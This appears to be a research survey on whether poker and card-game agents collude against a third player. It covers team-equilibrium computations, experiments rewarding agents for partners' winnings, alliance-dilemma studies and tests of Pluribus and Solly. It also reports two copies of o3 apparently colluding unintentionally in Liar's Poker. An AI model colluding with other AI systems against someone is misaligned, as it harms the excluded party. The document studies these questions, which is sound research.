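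The auxiliary game's opening move has one option for each of Anna's plans, so their algorithm, fictitious team-play, avoids writing out the whole game. In each round, it computes the team's best reply to Carl's average strategy so far, adds that reply to the team's average, and then computes Carl's best reply to the team's updated average. Over successive rounds, the averages approach an equilibrium.

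Faster methods build the mixture from a small number of plans, which is usually enough for a good one. Zhang, An and Černý (2020), in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, begin with a single joint plan. They find Carl's best defence, add the plan that would earn the most against it, and recompute the best mixture, repeating these steps until no new plan helps. In each joint plan, one partner may randomise while the other plays a fixed strategy, which greatly reduces the search. They solved twelve-card Kuhn poker in 10 seconds, while two earlier methods failed to finish in five hours. The best mixture used 10 plans in that game and 63 in a version of Leduc poker. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, independently developed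 a similar method.

Another approach puts an imaginary coordinator in charge of the team. The coordinator doesn't see the partners' cards, so it gives an instruction for each card they might hold, such as "bet with a 4 and check with anything else". The result is again a two-player game, so CFR applies. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm*, report speeds 168 to 694 times those of earlier methods on four small versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker.

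Carminati and colleagues also convert the team's problem into a two-player game with perfect recall, and prove that the size of its most compact form is at most of the order of *H*(*b* + 1)^(*k* + 1). Here *H* is the number of positions in the original game, *b* is the largest number of actions at any point and *k* measures how much one partner knows that the other doesn't. With two actions, each increase of 1 in *k* triples this limit. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they show that no method can do essentially better in the worst case. Anna has to consider only three possible cards for Ben in four-card Kuhn poker but 1,225 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so exact values are available only for very small games.

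### What the plans are worth in Kuhn and Leduc poker

Farina and colleagues computed the exact value of the best joint plan with the opponent in each of the three seats. The table gives Carl's average loss in chips per hand, with a minus sign where he still wins. In both games, each player starts by putting one chip in the pot. The Leduc versions allow one raise per round.

| Game | Carl first | Carl second | Carl third | Average over seats |
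|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.0379 | 0.0265 | −0.0417 | 0.0076 |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 0.0664 | 0.0380 | −0.0140 | 0.0301 |
| Leduc, 9 cards | 0.2765 | 0.3450 | 0.2926 | 0.3047 |
| Leduc, 12 cards | 0.1422 | 0.1420 | 0.0850 | 0.1231 |

If all three players used the same strategies and rotated seats, each would average zero, so the last column is a fair measure of what the partnership is worth. It ranges from nothing in three-card Kuhn to almost a third of a chip per hand in nine-card Leduc. The 2018 estimates for Leduc differ noticeably from these values. With Carl third in the twelve-card version, the earlier estimate was a loss of 0.0223 per hand for the team, but the team can win 0.0850. The earlier run of fictitious team-play stopped after 1,000 rounds, and an error of even 1 per cent of the range of payoffs is 0.21 chips in this game.

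In four-card Kuhn poker, we can compare the joint plans with the self-interested equilibria that Szafron and colleagues worked out. Carl's average results, in ninety-sixths of a chip per hand, are:

| Carl's seat | Self-interested equilibria | Best joint plan against him |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2 to −3 | −3.6 |
| Second | −2 | −2.5 |
| Third | +4 to +5 | +4 |

When Carl sits third, the best joint plan takes no more from him than he would lose if the second player never bluffed after a check. Over three hands, with Carl in each seat once, he loses about 2.2 ninety-sixths of a chip to joint planning. He loses 1 ninety-sixth if Anna and Ben only choose the self-interested equilibria that suit them best, bluffing from the second seat when Carl is first but not when he is third. Anna and Ben can therefore get nearly half of the value of collusion in this game through favours that don't reduce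 the giver's own winnings and require no shared draw.

Leduc poker shows more clearly what the shared draw adds. Farina and colleagues computed the best result for a team limited to a single plan, in which one partner's play is fixed and the other randomises alone. In the nine-card game, this team earns 0.180 chips per hand averaged over the seats, against 0.305 with unlimited plans. At least 59 per cent of the gain therefore needs no shared draw. The share may be higher, because two partners who both randomised independently might do better than the single plan. A team drawing from three plans earns 0.281. In a six-card version with two raises per round, where Carl plays third, the team earns 0.245 with a single plan, 0.704 with two and 0.836 at the optimum. Partners in these games could therefore get most of the benefit by agreeing on only two or three plans.

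Zhang and colleagues compared coordinated and separate play in Kuhn poker with 8 to 12 cards, with the opponent acting last. They report that coordination reduced the team's losses by 59 to 77 per cent. In the twelve-card game, the team lost 0.055 chips with separate strategies and 0.014 with a joint plan. But they computed the separate strategies only to within 0.06 chips, a margin larger than the difference between the two losses. Farina and colleagues' single plan loses 0.0227 chips in the same game. Players with separate strategies could use that plan, since it needs no shared draw, so coordination reduces the loss in that game by at most about 38 per cent.

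### From computed plans to learned ones

All these values are upper limits on what two colluders can take from an opponent who plays optimally against them. This opponent knows that the other two are a team and which plans they might use, but not which plan they have drawn. Carl can lose more if he doesn't suspect collusion. In the two-table game, Anna and Ben can take 1 from him every round if he always sits at the west table. The limits also assume that the partners don't cheat by revealing their cards.

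These joint plans are instructed collusion. A central program computes both partners' strategies together, values a chip equally whichever partner wins it (a partner weight of λ = 1), and gives the partners a secret draw. Self-interested learners are not rewarded for a partner's winnings and have no obvious source for such a draw. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) considers teams whose members have different payoffs, which is closer to the learners' situation, but it still assumes the teams from the start.

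Reward alone may not lead the partners to their best equilibrium. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* notes that researchers can efficiently approximate some Nash equilibrium between a team and a single opponent, but the team's best equilibrium remains hard to find. A learning process could easily settle on an equilibrium that wastes most of the partners' advantage, like the one with Carl at the east table.

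Farina and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a step they added to speed up their algorithm. They had agents play each other with CFR+, rewarding each team member for the team's total winnings, and collected one pair of plans from each round. They then computed the best mixture of these plans. After 10,000 rounds of nine-card Leduc with the opponent playing third, this mixture guaranteed the team 0.125 chips per hand, compared with 0.293 for the best joint plan. In the twelve-card game, it guaranteed 0.036 out of a possible 0.085. In these two games, self-play therefore supplied plans worth less than half of what collusion could earn, even though the agents had a fully shared reward and a separate program chose the mixture. Other researchers have trained teams with reinforcement learning, also using a shared reward.

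## Experiments that make agents value each other's winnings

The joint plans in the previous section value a chip equally whichever partner wins it. Mazrooei and colleagues instead trained poker agents that valued a partner's chip at some fraction λ of their own. They needed known colluders on which to test a detection method, and they wanted the agents to find their own ways of colluding. If players *i* and *j* are partners, a hand that ends at *z* gives player *i* the reward

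*û*ᵢ(*z*) = *u*ᵢ(*z*) + λ*u*ⱼ(*z*),

where *u* stands for a player's actual winnings. Player *j*'s reward has the same form with the two exchanged. In the hand where Anna held two aces, Ben lost 40 chips and Anna won 60. With λ = 0.5, Ben's reward for that hand is −40 + 30 = −10. With λ = 0.9 it is −40 + 54 = +14, so training would now favour his raise with a seven and a two.

A sacrifice is worthwhile in this sense when the partner gains more than 1/λ times what the agent gives up. If Ben gives up 10 chips, Anna must gain more than 33 chips at λ = 0.3, 20 at λ = 0.5 and 11 at λ = 0.9 for the sacrifice to be worthwhile.

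Mazrooei and colleagues ran CFR on [2-4] hold'em with these rewards and trained a separate pair of strategies for each pair of seats. Because the rewards encouraged the pair to collude, their collusion was not emergent. The player in the remaining seat trained alongside them on its own winnings, so it learned to limit the damage from their collusion. In the test matches, however, the colluders faced a normal strategy from the unmodified game, which had never been trained against a colluding pair.

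### How much the colluders won

The 2013 paper gives the pair's average advantage as 53.08 mbb/g with λ = 0.9. Mazrooei's thesis lists 58.69 mbb/g for λ = 0.9 and 53.08 for λ = 0.99, so the paper may have taken its number from the wrong row. Either way, the pair together gains, and the outsider loses, a little over half a chip per hand. Mazrooei and colleagues consider such an advantage large enough for a human player to make a steady long-term profit.

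The thesis reports a million-hand match for each seating and each value of λ. The table shows the pair's combined winnings in mbb/g.

| λ | Seats 1 and 2 | Seats 1 and 3 | Seats 2 and 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −276.4 | 181.7 | 94.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | −270.9 | 186.2 | 96.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | −267.6 | 192.3 | 104.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | −259.8 | 282.8 | 153.1 | 58.7 |
| 0.99 | −255.8 | 259.2 | 155.8 | 53.1 |
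| 0.999 | −255.3 | 260.0 | 153.2 | 52.7 |

Each average is uncertain by about ±3 mbb/g because of luck, so the gain at λ = 0.3 is barely distinguishable from zero. The gain at λ = 0.5 is real but small, and it grows sixfold between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9.

The individual results suggest why. The next table compares each player's winnings at λ = 0.9 with the winnings from the same seat when nobody colluded.

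| Colluders' seats | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +12 | +5 | −17 (outsider) |
| 1 and 3 | −204 | −101 (outsider) | +305 |
| 2 and 3 | −58 (outsider) | +93 | −35 |

When the colluders sat in seats 1 and 3, the player in seat 1 gave up 204 mbb/g and its partner gained 305. Two thirds of the partner's gain came from the player in seat 1 and the rest from the outsider. At λ = 0.9, this trade raises the reward of the player in seat 1 by 0.9 × 305 − 204, or about 71. At λ = 0.5, it would lower that reward by about 51. The trade breaks even at λ = 0.67, which fits the result at λ = 0.5, where the player in seat 1 made no such sacrifice and won slightly more than it did without collusion.

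These figures show who paid whom but not which bets caused the transfers. Raising after every raise by a partner would produce this kind of transfer, but so would other habits.

Over a full rotation of the seats, each colluder comes out about 29 mbb/g ahead, because the partners take turns making the sacrifice. But CFR trained these strategies on single hands, so training rewarded each sacrifice immediately, through the weight λ, and did not connect it with the partner's sacrifice in another hand.

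### Why a weight of 0.9 did best

Agents that value both partners' chips almost equally win less than agents with a slight preference for their own. Mazrooei explains that when λ is very close to 1 and the outsider has folded, it makes almost no difference to the partners which of them wins the pot, so they act more or less at random. She recommends a lower λ so that the colluders still behave believably at that point.

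This explains the strange-looking play but not the smaller joint winnings. Once the outsider has folded, his loss is fixed, and the partners' later play only determines how they split it.

The difference comes entirely from seats 1 and 3, where the pair won 283 mbb/g at λ = 0.9 and about 260 at the two higher values. In the other seatings the higher values did about as well or slightly better. The player in seat 1 gave up 204 mbb/g at λ = 0.9 but only 88 at λ = 0.99, so training seems to have found two different ways of working together. CFR isn't guaranteed to find the better one in a three-player game. Averaged over the seats, the pair won 5.6 mbb/g more at 0.9 than at 0.99, with an uncertainty of about ±4.5, and Mazrooei tested nothing between 0.5 and 0.9. The evidence for a jump somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 0.9 is the best value.

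The colluders' advantage was much smaller in a mixed population. In matches among fourteen kinds of agent, the two strong colluders won 36.6 and 36.1 mbb/g on average, compared with 32.1 for the strong normal agent. But each colluder played normally unless its partner was at the table, which happened in only 12 of its 78 possible matches. If the extra 4.3 mbb/g came from those matches alone, each colluder gained about 28 mbb/g in them, close to the 29 above. A strong agent that always defended itself as though the others were colluding did worse than the normal agent, winning only 20.1 mbb/g.

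### Why a shared reward may not be enough

Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues (2021) argue in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from sampled play without a description of the game, often fails to benefit from a shared random draw, even when teammates share every reward. Each agent acts only on its own policy.

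They tested this in a game much like the one with the two tables. Two teammates and an opponent each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices, and the team scores only if both teammates match the opponent. In their uneven version, a match on the left is worth 100 and a match on the right 50. With a shared draw, the team can play left together a third of the time and right together otherwise, which guarantees an average of 33.3. If the teammates randomise separately, they can guarantee an average of at most 17.2.

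The teammates split every payoff equally, but three existing learning methods failed to reach the coordinated result. One of them, SIC-MADDPG, gives the teammates a common signal, but they have to learn to attach the same meaning to it.

Cacciamani and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The agents first play many practice games in which teammates can see each other's private information, including each other's moves. The researchers record these games and then delete the information that a player would not have had in the real game. In the second stage, each teammate gets a neural network that takes in only what that teammate may see in the real game, plus a signal drawn just before play. Training adjusts the networks and the probabilities of the signals together until the team's joint behaviour resembles the recorded games. It also pushes the networks towards a definite action for each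 signal, so that their actions depend on the signal.

With this method, average rewards over ten runs came close to the best possible in the coordination games. It also worked in a patrolling game, where two defenders have three moves to reach one of four sites and succeed only if both are at the site the opponent then attacks. Defenders who pick sites independently can both be at the attacked site in only one game in 16, compared with one in four if they choose using a shared random signal. The trained pair reached the optimal reward, and maps of their movements showed both defenders going to the same site for each signal.

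Neither game gives the teammates hidden cards. Cacciamani and colleagues prove that their first stage yields an optimal joint plan when the only thing teammates can't see is each other's moves. Poker partners don't meet this condition because they also can't see each other's cards. The experiments show that agents with a shared reward can miss half of the available gain, but not how much poker agents would miss.

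### Training teams to play many plans

Self-play can also fail because teammates settle into a poor joint strategy and stay there. *Fictitious Cross-play* (Xu, Liang and Yu, 2023) gives a simple team game in which self-play has a high probability of missing the global equilibrium. In a global equilibrium, neither team can gain even if its members change strategy together.

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, deal with both problems by keeping a collection of joint strategies. (TMECor is their abbreviation for an equilibrium in which teammates share a draw.) Each round has four steps:

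1. Play every joint strategy in one team's collection against every one in the other's, and record the average results.
2. Find the best probabilities for drawing from each collection, as in a small two-player game.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train each team, with a reward shared by its members, to beat the other team's mixture.
4. Add the newly trained joint strategies to the collections and repeat.

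During training, the part of the program that estimates how well a team is doing has access to all its members' cards, but each member acts on its own information. The procedure resembles Zhang and colleagues' method of adding one plan at a time, but uses a trained network instead of an exact calculation.

A variant called Mix-and-Match also lets a team combine one member's strategy from one round with another's from a different round. Ten pairs of strategies then give a two-player team 100 combinations without further training.

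The poker results used exact calculations instead of reinforcement learning. The exact version needed fewer rounds than fictitious team-play to get close to equilibrium in four-player Kuhn poker with 13 ranks and in a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Dice. But McAleer and colleagues report that progress in Kuhn poker eventually stalled.

The reinforcement learning tests used a football simulation in which each player could see its own team, the ball and only the three nearest opponents. Team-PSRO beat ordinary self-play in head-to-head rating and in goal difference against the built-in opponent, and Mix-and-Match did better still. The self-play teams had the same learning algorithm and shared reward, so the advantage must come from how Team-PSRO chose opponents and combined strategies. But football has two full teams whose players know their partners, so it resembles poker between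 two rival partnerships more than poker in which a pair teams up against a single victim.

Later work improves the training step. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) has teammates update their strategies one after another, each adjusting to the changes already made, which guarantees that the team's reward does not fall. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) deals with teams whose members have different abilities. In its demonstration matches, the new method won 100, 59 and 85 per cent of games against teams trained with MAPPO and two other methods, while Team-PSRO, which itself uses MAPPO, won 95, 20 and 10 per cent against the same teams. Teams with the same fully shared reward can thus differ greatly in strength because of the learning algorithm alone.

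### Games with partners in the rules

In DouDizhu, a popular Chinese card game, two Peasants play as a team against a Landlord. Each player sees only their own cards and those already played. The first player to run out of cards wins, and if that is a Peasant, both Peasants win. A Peasant may therefore play a low single card only to help the other finish, the kind of help that would count as collusion in poker.

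*DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) trained agents for this game from scratch by self-play. Each of the three seats has its own neural network. After each game, the networks learn to predict the final result from the situation and the cards played. The agents choose the move with the best predicted result, apart from occasional random moves. On one server with four graphics processors, the program outperformed a set of hand-written rules within half a day. After ten days it surpassed DeltaDou, an earlier program that was about as good as top human players and had taken two months to train. DouZero ranked first among 344 programs on the Botzone site.

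These rankings show that plain self-play with a shared result can produce very strong play in a three-player game with hidden cards and a team of two. Because they combine results from both roles, we can't tell from them how much of the strength comes from cooperation between the Peasants. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a successor, PerfectDou, that also relies on plain self-play.

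Self-play probably works better in DouDizhu than in the coordination games of Cacciamani and colleagues. DouDizhu players move in turn and see every card played, so one Peasant can respond to what the other has just done. In the coordination games, teammates choose without seeing each other's moves.

OpenAI Five, a system that reached expert level in the video game Dota 2, where two teams of five compete, used a weight called team spirit to set how far each agent's reward depended on its teammates' results. Its designers increased this weight gradually during training. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) suggests the same approach for larger groups, because working out whose action earned a shared reward becomes much harder as the group grows. A high partner weight can therefore slow learning even when it gives the agents the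 right incentive.

### Random and uncertain sharing

Baker's own experiments changed who shared with whom in every episode. The program divided the agents at random into groups, some with only one member. For each agent, it drew a weight between 0 and 1 for the agent's own reward and one for each other group member's, then scaled these weights to add up to 1. If Anna drew 0.8 for herself and 0.4 for Ben, her final weights were two thirds and one third, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. Each agent saw the weights only with random noise added, and the amount of noise varied from agent to agent. In the tests, Baker removed both the sharing and the noise, so each agent was rewarded only for its own results and saw the exact weights.

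One test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average in training. Agents trained only on their own rewards learned to always defect, while those trained with random sharing learned to cooperate. When their information was blurred, the agents trained with sharing also reliably learned to defect more against a partner who always defected than against one who always cooperated. This reciprocity never emerged when groups shared rewards almost equally and every agent knew exactly who was in its group, because an agent that already knows whether it is facing a friend doesn't need to watch how the other behaves.

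The game Oasis comes closer to collusion. Three agents compete for food that can sustain only two of them, and they can attack each other. An agent earns 1 point for each step it survives. When it dies, it loses 100 points and sits out for 100 steps before returning. Two agents can team up to keep the third away from the food, but either may have an incentive to abandon a wounded ally.

Agents trained only on their own rewards did not pair up against a third, and deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. After training with random, uncertain reward sharing, up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent, which suggests that the other two had allied against it. The self-interested agents could have formed the same alliance, since two agents that Baker trained as a fixed team consistently controlled the food and did better than the pairs that had formed by themselves.

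The agents in Oasis were self-interested when Baker tested them, but their training had rewarded them for helping others. Although nobody chose which two would team up, this training means the result falls short of emergent collusion. A record of the test games alone could easily suggest otherwise. The agents also needed a lot of practice. In Oasis, 1,000 rounds of training amounted to about 3.8 million episodes.

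### Not knowing whether interests align

Blurring the agents' information made reciprocity more likely in Baker's work. But Orzan, Acar and colleagues found in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) that uncertainty reduced cooperation when agents were rewarded for their own results throughout. In each round, two agents from a pool of ten had four coins each and decided whether to contribute them to a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by a factor *f* and split it equally.

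For each coin contributed, each player receives *f*/2 coins. At *f* = 3.5, the contributor gets back more than it put in. At *f* = 1.5, the contributor loses a quarter of a coin and the other player gains three quarters, so a self-interested agent should keep its coins, while one with a partner weight above 1/3 should contribute. When *f* is below 1, contributing reduces the pair's total winnings.

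The agents trained on values of *f* between 0.5 and 3.5. In some runs they saw the true value, and in others they saw it with random noise (standard deviation 2). The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices at the end of training, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is a calculated benchmark. Since *f* averages 2 in training, the break-even point, a self-interested agent with a noisy reading does best by contributing only when the reading is above 2.

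| *f* | True value known | Noisy reading | Noisy reading, imagined copy | Best self-interested rule with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 31 | 23 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 16 | 45 | 40 |
| 3.5 | 98 | 40 | 78 | 77 |

At *f* = 3.5, cooperation fell from 98 to 40 per cent. Some decline was unavoidable, because even the best rule would cooperate only 77 per cent of the time with such poor information, but the agents fell far below that level. The fall from 78 to 16 per cent at *f* = 1.5 is less meaningful than it seems, because self-interested agents that know the true value should not contribute there at all, and a simpler learning method did settle on defection. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the neural networks may have carried over behaviour learned in the more numerous games that reward cooperation.

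In the runs with an imagined copy, 90 per cent of an agent's reward was what it would have earned against another agent behaving exactly as it did. This brought cooperation close to the benchmark at *f* = 3.5. It also made agents contribute nearly a third of the time at *f* = 0.5, where both players lose by contributing. These games have no third player to harm, so their only relevance to collusion is the incentive to help a partner.

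### How far the partner weight goes

In hold'em, the weight λ mattered mainly because it made large sacrifices worthwhile. Below the break-even point, the colluders gained about 10 mbb/g at most, and well above it they gained more than 50. A slight shared interest, such as a small side payment between two players, might therefore have little effect in this game. The break-even point would be different in other games, since it depends on how much a partner gains for each chip a player gives up.

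The weight on a partner's winnings does not determine which of several ways of cooperating the partners use, nor does it give them a shared random draw hidden from their opponents. Nobody has calculated the best joint plan for [2-4] hold'em, so it is unknown whether 59 mbb/g is most of what a pair could win or only a small part.

The zero in the top row of the hold'em table also doesn't rule out collusion among self-interested agents. When three copies of the same agent rotate through the seats, each wins zero on average however they play, even if the normal strategies for two of the seats happen to favour each other at the third's expense.

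## Experiments with agents that are paid only for their own winnings

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains self-interested agents in poker, or a similar card game, with three or more players and measures whether some of them cooperate against another. Much of the best-known poker research used the two-player game, in which, as Plaat notes, opponents cannot collude. The most direct evidence on self-interested learners comes from simpler games without private cards, where researchers looked for alliances and found none unless they added something to the game. Several groups have built strong programs for multiplayer card games, but they measured how much the programs won, not how copies of a program behaved toward each other.

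### When two players could gain from an alliance

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind studied games in which two players would gain by cooperating against a third, but each has a reason not to. They call this an alliance dilemma. To find one, they fix the third player's strategy and examine the payoffs that remain for the other two. Let *R* be what each gets if both cooperate and *P* what each gets if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets *S* and the other gets *T*. The pair faces a dilemma if

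*R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, and either *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*.

Hughes and colleagues call *T* > *R* greed, because a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. They call *P* > *S* fear, because a player who cooperates alone does worse than if neither cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma that Anna and Ben play at Carl's expense, with *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 5 and *S* = 0, has both. A dilemma is strict if 2*R* is also greater than *T* + *S*, so that steady cooperation earns the pair more than taking turns to exploit each other.

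To see how common alliance dilemmas are, researchers generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions each, and tried 11 fixed strategies for one of the players. They found an alliance dilemma in 54 per cent of the games, and 12 per cent of these dilemmas were strict. Dilemmas were more common when the fixed strategy was more predictable.

One example is Matching, a game in which three players each choose *a* or *b* at the same time. A player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing, and the others get 1/2 each. If all three agree, each gets 1/3. Suppose Carl always plays *a*. Anna and Ben could both play *b* and leave Carl with nothing. But if Ben plays *b* only with probability *x*, Anna earns an average of *x*/2 by playing *b* and *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/3 by playing *a*. Anna therefore does better with *a* unless Ben is certain to play *b*.

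Both players choosing *b* is a Nash equilibrium, but the simulated learners stayed there only if they started there. From every other starting point, they drifted towards *a* and ended up with 1/3 each. In Matching, Anna loses nothing by leaving the alliance, and any doubt about Ben gives her a reason to leave, unlike the couple choosing between the opera and the football, who would each lose by staying away from the other.

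The learners did even worse in Odd One Out, where a player wins everything by choosing differently from the other two. If Carl always plays *a*, Anna and Ben can earn 3/8 each on average by playing *a* three quarters of the time. But each could win more by being the odd one out, so both tended towards never playing *a*, which makes Carl the odd one out and gives him the whole payoff. Small differences in the starting point or learning speed led to very different paths.

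### Learning to exchange chips

Hughes and colleagues then trained neural networks on a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each in their own colour. On each turn, a player takes one of these chips and either gives it to another player or throws it away. After 15 turns, the player with the most chips gets a payoff of 1, shared equally in a tie. If everyone throws everything away, all three tie with no chips and get 1/3 each. If Anna and Ben exchange chips while Carl throws his away, they get 1/2 each and he gets nothing, but whoever gives first may get nothing back.

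None of these games has private cards. In Matching and Odd One Out, players don't see each other's current choices, while in Gifting they take turns and the rules give no player secret information.

| Players in Gifting | What they learned | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent learners | All throw their chips away | 1/3 each |
| A learner, a bot that copies its moves, and another learner | The first learner and the bot exchange chips | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
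| Two learners that can sign binding contracts and one that can't | The two with contracts exchange chips | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Three learners with contracts backed by a penalty | Two of them exchange chips | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The independent learners quickly reached the three-way draw, on average over ten training runs. They were able to learn to give chips away, however. When the researchers replaced one learner with a bot that copied the first learner's moves, the first learner gave its chips to the bot because the bot always returned them. This alliance is not emergent, since the bot is a programmed ally, but it suggests that the learners had lacked a partner they could rely on to reciprocate.

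A contract can replace that reliability. On each turn, every agent may propose a deal that names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents propose the same deal, the program forces both to carry it out. When all three agents could sign contracts, they competed for partners and discarded fewer chips. In 50 test games, agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

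In a weaker version, agents could break their contracts, but an agent that failed to keep its promise within six steps lost 1 point. This was harder to learn because agents act more or less at random early in training, so they break many contracts and learn never to sign one. The researchers therefore made each agent propose a randomly chosen contract with a probability of at least one half during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away and only later contracts to exchange them. They gave away fewer chips than agents with binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues suggest this was probably because they still broke some agreements.

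The experiment in which all three agents could sign binding contracts comes close to emergent collusion as defined here. Each agent's reward was its own payoff, nobody told it whom to side with, and two could gain only at the third's expense. When only two agents could sign, the designers had in effect chosen the pair. But even with three signers, the designers had added enforceable deals to the rules, which poker does not have.

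### A model with hidden cards

A mathematical model of a small poker game is closer to the missing experiment in one respect, because its players have private cards. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* describes three players who slowly adjust how often they bet, bluff and call to increase their profits. The deck has four cards, and a player with the lowest card must check or fold. Play never becomes stable and, depending on the size of the pot, either repeats in cycles or varies chaotically for long periods. However, the players' average profits stay close to those in one of the game's equilibria.

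In this model, no pair does noticeably better over time than it would at an equilibrium of self-interested players. One player can still favour another at equilibrium. With a pot of five chips, the first player can bluff more often, which moves up to 1/120 of a chip per hand from the second player to the third without reducing the first player's own winnings. However, the model is meant for players with short memories, so nobody would be rewarded later for such a favour.

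### Five copies of Pluribus against one human

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. Brown and Sandholm trained it by self-play with a version of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) that samples hands instead of working through the whole game. Each training iteration updates one player's strategy based only on that player's own winnings. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. In a real game, Pluribus follows the trained strategy in the first betting round and usually searches for a better one in later rounds.

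In one test, the professionals Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The program beat them by an average of 32 milli big blinds per game, with a standard error of 15. Brown and Sandholm write that the copies "could not intentionally collude" because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents or know who they are.

In the other test, one copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that the researchers had asked the professionals not to collude. This copy had no other copy at the table to help it, so skill alone can explain a win over professionals, and the five copies' win over Ferguson and Elias is poor evidence of collusion. The single copy's higher win rate doesn't show that the five copies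 played independently either, because the opponents were different and both margins of error are wide.

Brown and Sandholm reduced the effect of lucky and unlucky cards by replaying each of Ferguson's and Elias's hands with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracting the copy's result from the human's. This method can't reveal collusion, because identical programs that rotate seats win zero on average however they play.

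To test for collusion, researchers could seat the same outsider first with five copies of a program from one training run, then with five equally strong programs that had never trained together. If the outsider lost more to the copies, that would suggest their shared training was the cause. The test would miss habits common to every run, as in Leduc poker.

The number of hands needed depends on the size of the effect. In Mazrooei and colleagues' shortened game, colluders rewarded for each other's winnings took about 59 mbb/g from the outsider. If each table's result had a standard error of 15 mbb/g, as in the match with Ferguson and Elias, the difference between the tables would have a standard error of about 21. A loss of 59 would then be detectable, but a loss of 10 would not. Researchers would need about 180,000 hands per table to detect a loss of 10, which is impractical with human professionals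 but not with a program in the outsider's seat.

The copies of Pluribus could still have coordinated unintentionally. When Pluribus searches for a move, it estimates the other players' cards by assuming they have been playing its own strategy. This is roughly true of the other copies but not of Ferguson, so each copy may interpret the others' bets more accurately than his. The copies would then share a convention that nobody had arranged. It is not known whether this affected Ferguson's or Elias's results.

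### Liar's Poker, where nobody drops out

Six-player Hold'em may offer fewer chances to collude than the number of players suggests. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reasoning* that most players fold in the first betting round, which often leaves only two in the hand. They trained an agent called Solly on Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which every player stays in until the end.

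In their three-player version, each player receives three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all three hands, for example "four 2s". The next player must make a higher bid or challenge. Once both other players have challenged, the bidder can keep that bid or make one more. The last bidder wins 1 unit from each of the others if the bid was correct and pays each of them 1 unit if it was not.

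Solly learned by self-play with one network for all seats. Over 100 hands against two experienced human players at a time, it won 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15, so it may have been no better than them. Dewey and colleagues also trained a new agent to win as much as possible from two fixed copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per round from copies with very little training and about 0.25 from well-trained ones.

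This setup has the right number of copies of Solly for a collusion test, but it measures the best result the outsider can get against them. The outsider could break even on average over the three seats by playing exactly like Solly, whatever Solly's habits were. Its best possible result is therefore never below zero, even if the copies would seriously harm a player with a different style.

In a preliminary test, Solly played against two copies of OpenAI's language model o3. One copy won 15 points per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect "a subtle form of collusion". Both copies made bids that reflected their cards and assumed that other players' bids did too, so the copy that bid straight after the other learned much about its hand. Nobody had trained or instructed them to do this. Most of the winning copy's gain came from the other copy, which got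 nothing in return. By the definitions used here, this is accidental collusion at most. Solly's loss may also be luck, since the standard error was 3 points even in its two-player match of 1,000 hands against o3.

### Other card games, tested one seat at a time

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained a single network to play all four seats of Big 2, a game in which players race to get rid of 13 cards each. The winner gains a point for every card left in the other three hands, and each loser loses a point for every card they still hold. The network learned from the decisions made in every seat, with a reward based on this score.

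Patwa tested one trained copy at a time against three identical opponents that followed fixed rules or played at random. The best version won 43.5 per cent of games against the strongest type of opponent, compared with the 25 per cent expected of an equal player. But Patwa never put two trained copies at a table with an outsider, so these results don't show whether the copies would cooperate. Each training run took between 7 and 13 hours on a laptop, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to be the reason that nobody has tried this.

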